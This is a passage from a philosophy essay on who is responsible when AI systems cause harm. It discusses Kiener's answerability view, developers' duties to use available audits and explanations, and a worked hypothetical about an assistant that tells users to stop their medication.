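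None of this requires that anyone could have predicted the crash or explained the software. Kiener says that an answer can be short, and that being answerable doesn't require a sophisticated account of what happened. Explanations therefore don't make developers responsible in his sense, but they do affect how good an answer developers can give. A family learns much less from hearing only that the company did its best than from hearing what went wrong and what the company has changed.

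Critics can object that this changes the subject. Matthias asked when it is fair to hold people responsible, and much of the debate since has been about blame. On Kiener's view, faultless developers must answer for a harm but are not to blame for it, so a culpability gap could remain. Some philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, also reject the claim that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. Kiener, who has since developed his view in a book (Kiener, 2025), argues that strict answerability best explains what people like the driver owe to those they harm, but he doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive.

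Others place the fault in developers' earlier decisions. Deborah Johnson, whose work Lima and colleagues discuss, argues that a responsibility gap can arise only from human choices, because developers could decide to build systems they understand and control. Koskinen's remark about tools that developers can't answer for suggests a similar view. If it is wrong to release a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, then not knowing what it will do is part of what the developers did wrong. But predictability comes in degrees, and nobody can predict everything a language model will write. The argument therefore needs a standard for how much developers must be able to predict, and that standard should depend on how much harm the system could do.

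A seminar abstract from the research centre CETEP gives another reason to hold people responsible even if they lacked knowledge and control. People learn from their mistakes, and the justifications they give can shape how they think in future. On this view, asking developers to account for a harm is worthwhile partly because it changes what they do next. An accurate explanation of the harm would make the right change more likely.

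### When being able to find out becomes a duty

Better explanations may also add to what developers should have known. Rosen's walker had no duty to search the property records before setting out, but if he had a phone that showed every boundary at a tap, he would be careless not to look. Similarly, if a method could reliably find hidden discrimination in an hour, the bank's developers would have little excuse for not running it.

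How far this duty extends depends on the resources a method takes and how well it works. In *AuditBench*, giving the model many texts to continue worked much better than ordinary chat, while steering it towards honesty worked worse. A developer could therefore have skipped the steering without neglecting her duty, but would have missed the best available check if she had not had the model continue texts. Her duty is to use the most effective checks she can reasonably carry out, which may not be explanations.

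New ways of changing a model can also add to developers' duties. 4TU.Ethics' *Responsible AI development, are explanations enough?* (2022) gives the example of an engineer who notices that a self-driving car mistakes stop signs for speed signs. Retraining the whole system might not fix the error. If she could correct it directly, she would have even less excuse for leaving it. But it warns that engineers don't learn from such methods what they owe to other people, and an engineer who doesn't know that may not see what needs changing.

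A company might respond by not looking for problems, since it can't report one it never found. This is a poor defence on most accounts of responsibility. FitzPatrick would count it as culpable incuriosity. Even Rosen might not excuse it, because a developer who avoids a test for fear of the result probably suspects that she ought to run it.

In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) argue that providing explanations is a duty for another reason. They think moral duties bind people who could in principle change places. A loan officer who would want to hear the bank's reasons if she were the applicant owes reasons to the applicant in front of her. If she approves an opaque system's recommendation and can say only that the AI recommended it, she acts as an instrument of the system. Their argument concerns the officer most directly, but she can't do her duty unless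 the developers give her an explanation she can use. If no method can supply faithful reasons, the duty can't require them, and the bank should instead stop asking her to approve recommendations she can't assess.

### Three users and one assistant

Kiener opens his paper with a real case in which Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. The sedative answer is similar, except that the user is an adult who asked for advice. Suppose the user follows it in March and ends up in hospital, and her family complains to the company in April.

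Holding developers responsible only if they predicted this particular answer seems too lenient, because then nobody would be responsible for what happened in March. The developers could expect people to ask about coming off medicines, and the danger of stopping some sedatives suddenly was well known, so they could have tested for it without any explanation method. A defender of reliability would ask how the assistant's advice compares with what users would otherwise find. Buijsman's experiments suggest that it also matters how many users follow the advice without checking it, since a rare mistake can do more harm than a common one if many more people act on it. On Kiener's view, the developers owe the family an answer even if they took every reasonable precaution. The user's decision to follow the advice doesn't remove this obligation, because the developers had to guard against people acting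 on bad advice.

Suppose the company does nothing, and in June a second user stops taking a similar sedative on the assistant's advice and has a seizure. The developers still can't explain the assistant's answer, but the complaint was enough to warn them. Because they could have added an instruction about sedatives in an afternoon, their ignorance of the assistant's inner workings doesn't excuse them for the seizure.

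In a third case, an explanation could affect whether the developers are responsible. Suppose that after the seizure they add the instruction, test it on sedatives and find that it works. In August a cheerful user asks about her antidepressant, and the assistant tells her to stop taking it that night. If the developers had good reason to think the problem was limited to sedatives, they may have an excuse. But suppose an engineer had found in July that the assistant tells cheerful people to stop whatever they are taking, and had confirmed this by changing the tone of the messages. In that case the company knew that users of other medicines were in danger, and it is responsible for having limited the instruction to sedatives.
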